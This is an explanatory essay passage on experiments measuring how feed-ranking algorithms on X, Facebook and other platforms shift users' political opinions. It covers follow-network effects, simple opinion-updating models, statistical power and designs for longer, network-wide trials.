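The clearest evidence that an existing ranker changed political opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran it without the company's involvement, using X's setting for choosing between the ranked and chronological feeds. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

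Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and switching it off for ranked-feed users.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
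| View investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their original feed. Only the four effects of switching on are statistically significant. On a combined index of political attitudes, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off moved people 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, and the margin of error rules out a shift in the opposite direction a third as large as the effect of switching on.

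Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation. The estimates for a combined measure of the two were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off.

The experiment therefore showed opinion moving in one direction, not the two sides moving apart. The earlier two-group formula allows for this when a feed is lopsided, as X's ranked feed was. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents as a group, the share was 54.2 per cent in ranked feeds and 52.4 per cent in chronological feeds.

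Averaging would predict from these shares that Democrats moved further, since the mix of their political posts changed more. Gauthier and colleagues found signs of the opposite, with most of the change among Republicans and independents and hardly any among Democrats. If so, people responded mainly to arguments they were already inclined to accept, which fits biased assimilation better than plain averaging. It would also mean that the parties moved further apart on these issues. But the researchers warn that the sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

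### Why switching off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Among those who started with the chronological feed, the share following at least one conservative account was 8.0 per cent if they stayed on it and 11.7 per cent if they switched to the ranked feed. The increase in follows of political activists came entirely from follows of conservative ones.

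These new follows also change the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent, in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than in those of people who hadn't. Among people who had used the algorithm before the study, switching it off did not lead them to drop the accounts they followed. This matches the earlier model in which links outlast the ranking that produced them.

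The explanation combines evidence from two groups. One group followed new accounts after the algorithm was switched on, and the other kept following the same accounts after it was switched off. The researchers didn't track the first group through a later switch back. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in relevant ways, such as how much control they want over what they see. The result held after adjustments for age, education, race and use of X, but these can't account for unmeasured traits such as personality.

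If the explanation is right, it also applies to the Facebook experiment with chronological feeds. By 2020, its participants had built up their friends, Pages and groups under years of ranking and suggestions. Their chronological feeds had the same effective homophily as their ranked ones. Earlier recommendations could have produced this result by shaping participants' links, but so could participants' own choice of like-minded contacts. The Facebook figures therefore don't establish whether the explanation is right.

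The X experiment has other limits. It covers one platform during one summer, under an owner whose preferences may affect the ranking, and X has since changed its ranking formula. About 85 per cent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, but the researchers could check this directly only for the minority who installed a browser extension. The participants were active users, and people who rarely open X would probably change less.

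### What a short trial can miss

If opinions change by slow averaging, an experiment lasting a few weeks may end before the change is large enough to measure. Suppose a person gives 2 per cent weight each week to the feed and the rest to their own current opinion, and an experiment moves the average stance in the feed by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's opinion moves by about 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 in the first week. After seven weeks, the total is about 0.014. (The exact figure is 0.013, because the pull weakens slightly as the opinion approaches the feed's new stance.)

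If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale, that is less than 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need roughly 15,000 people in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Adjusting for each person's opinion before the experiment would lower that to between 5,000 and 6,000 if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. In the X experiment, only 1,206 people began with the chronological feed.

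Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* argues similarly that most people have fairly stable attitudes on matters they consider important, so temporarily changing one of their information sources often has no measurable effect if the others stay the same.

This argument can be used to dismiss any null result. If there is no measurable effect after seven weeks, the weight on the feed may be 2 per cent, and if there is none after a year, it may be 0.2 per cent. The argument is testable only if the weight is specified, and a null result then limits how large the weight can be.

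The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues can provide a rough limit on the weight people give their feeds. If the two political sides are at 0.2 and 0.8, and sources without a clear lean are at 0.5, the treatment moved the average stance in a left-wing user's feed from 0.40 to 0.48. With a weight of 2 per cent a week, opinions would have moved by 0.017 over 13 weeks, or 0.06 standard deviations. This is about twice the largest of the seven near-zero estimates, so the result is some evidence against a weight of 2 per cent, but the margins of error were too wide to exclude it. A weight of 5 per cent would have produced an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which the researchers could rule out.

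That limit is fairly loose, since a feed with 5 per cent weight a week would supply 93 per cent of a person's opinion within a year, and even one with 2 per cent would supply 65 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every post expresses a political stance, which most Facebook posts don't. A null result over three months is therefore compatible with a feed that has a considerable effect on opinions over several years.

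However, slow averaging doesn't fit the X experiment well. With a weight of 2 per cent a week and a stance change of 0.1, the model predicts an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations after seven weeks. The measured effect was 0.12, and 0.04 is at the very bottom of its confidence interval. The weight would have to be about 6 per cent a week to produce 0.12. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events respond faster because they are less rigid than party loyalty. A feed may change what someone thinks of a new criminal investigation within weeks but not change their view of abortion for years. If so, it is wrong to use a single weight for all issues.

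### Longer and network-wide trials

A longer trial with repeated surveys could distinguish slow averaging from other explanations by showing how opinions change over time. The table shows the predicted change in opinion for the same stance change of 0.1. In both columns, people give the feed 2 per cent weight each week. In the second column, they also give 8 per cent to their initial opinion and 90 per cent to their current one.

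| Weeks since the feed changed | Pure averaging | Anchored updating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 26 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| 52 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

The two rules are hard to tell apart after seven weeks, but after a year one predicts three times as much change as the other. If averaging is right, detecting the change would take roughly 15,000 people at seven weeks but about 700 at a year. A large trial that found no change after a year would be strong evidence against a weight of 2 per cent.

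The longest trial so far lasted six months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, some kept their usual feeds and the others received one of five alternatives. The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and the fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. The fifth added news from a range of reliable outlets.

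Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The feed that added news and the one that demoted outrage reduced it most, by 0.044 and 0.042. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

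The effects of the six-month experiment are no larger than those of the one-week experiment on X, where warmth towards the other party changed by slightly more than two degrees. At two degrees a week, feelings would have changed by about 50 degrees in six months. The comparison is loose because the studies changed feeds in different ways and the longer one could alter only what people saw on desktop computers. Still, it suggests that feelings towards the other party respond quickly and then level off, which is closer to anchored updating than to slow averaging.

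Longer trials wouldn't capture effects that pass from one user to another. If a person's feed changes but their friends' feeds don't, the friends' opinions and posts still reflect the old ranking. Guess and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the Facebook experiment, and Stray and colleagues expect changing everyone's feed to have a larger effect than they measured. In the earlier example where only some people had ranked feeds, the difference between ranked and unranked users was less than half of the ranker's effect on the whole population.

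A network-wide trial would change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with other communities. It would also show whether people change what they post when the ranker rewards different things. Such a trial needs far more participants, because people in the same community tend to think alike. If membership of a community accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in opinions, 100,000 people in 500 communities provide about as much information as 9,000 people assigned individually. Only a platform could run a trial on this scale. Some links would run between communities with different feeds, which would blur the comparison.

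The explanation that new follows sustain the effect would be easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign new users a ranked or chronological feed for several months, then move everyone to a chronological one. If the explanation is right, the two groups' feeds and opinions should still differ after the switch, and the difference should be largest among people who followed the most accounts that the ranker had shown them.
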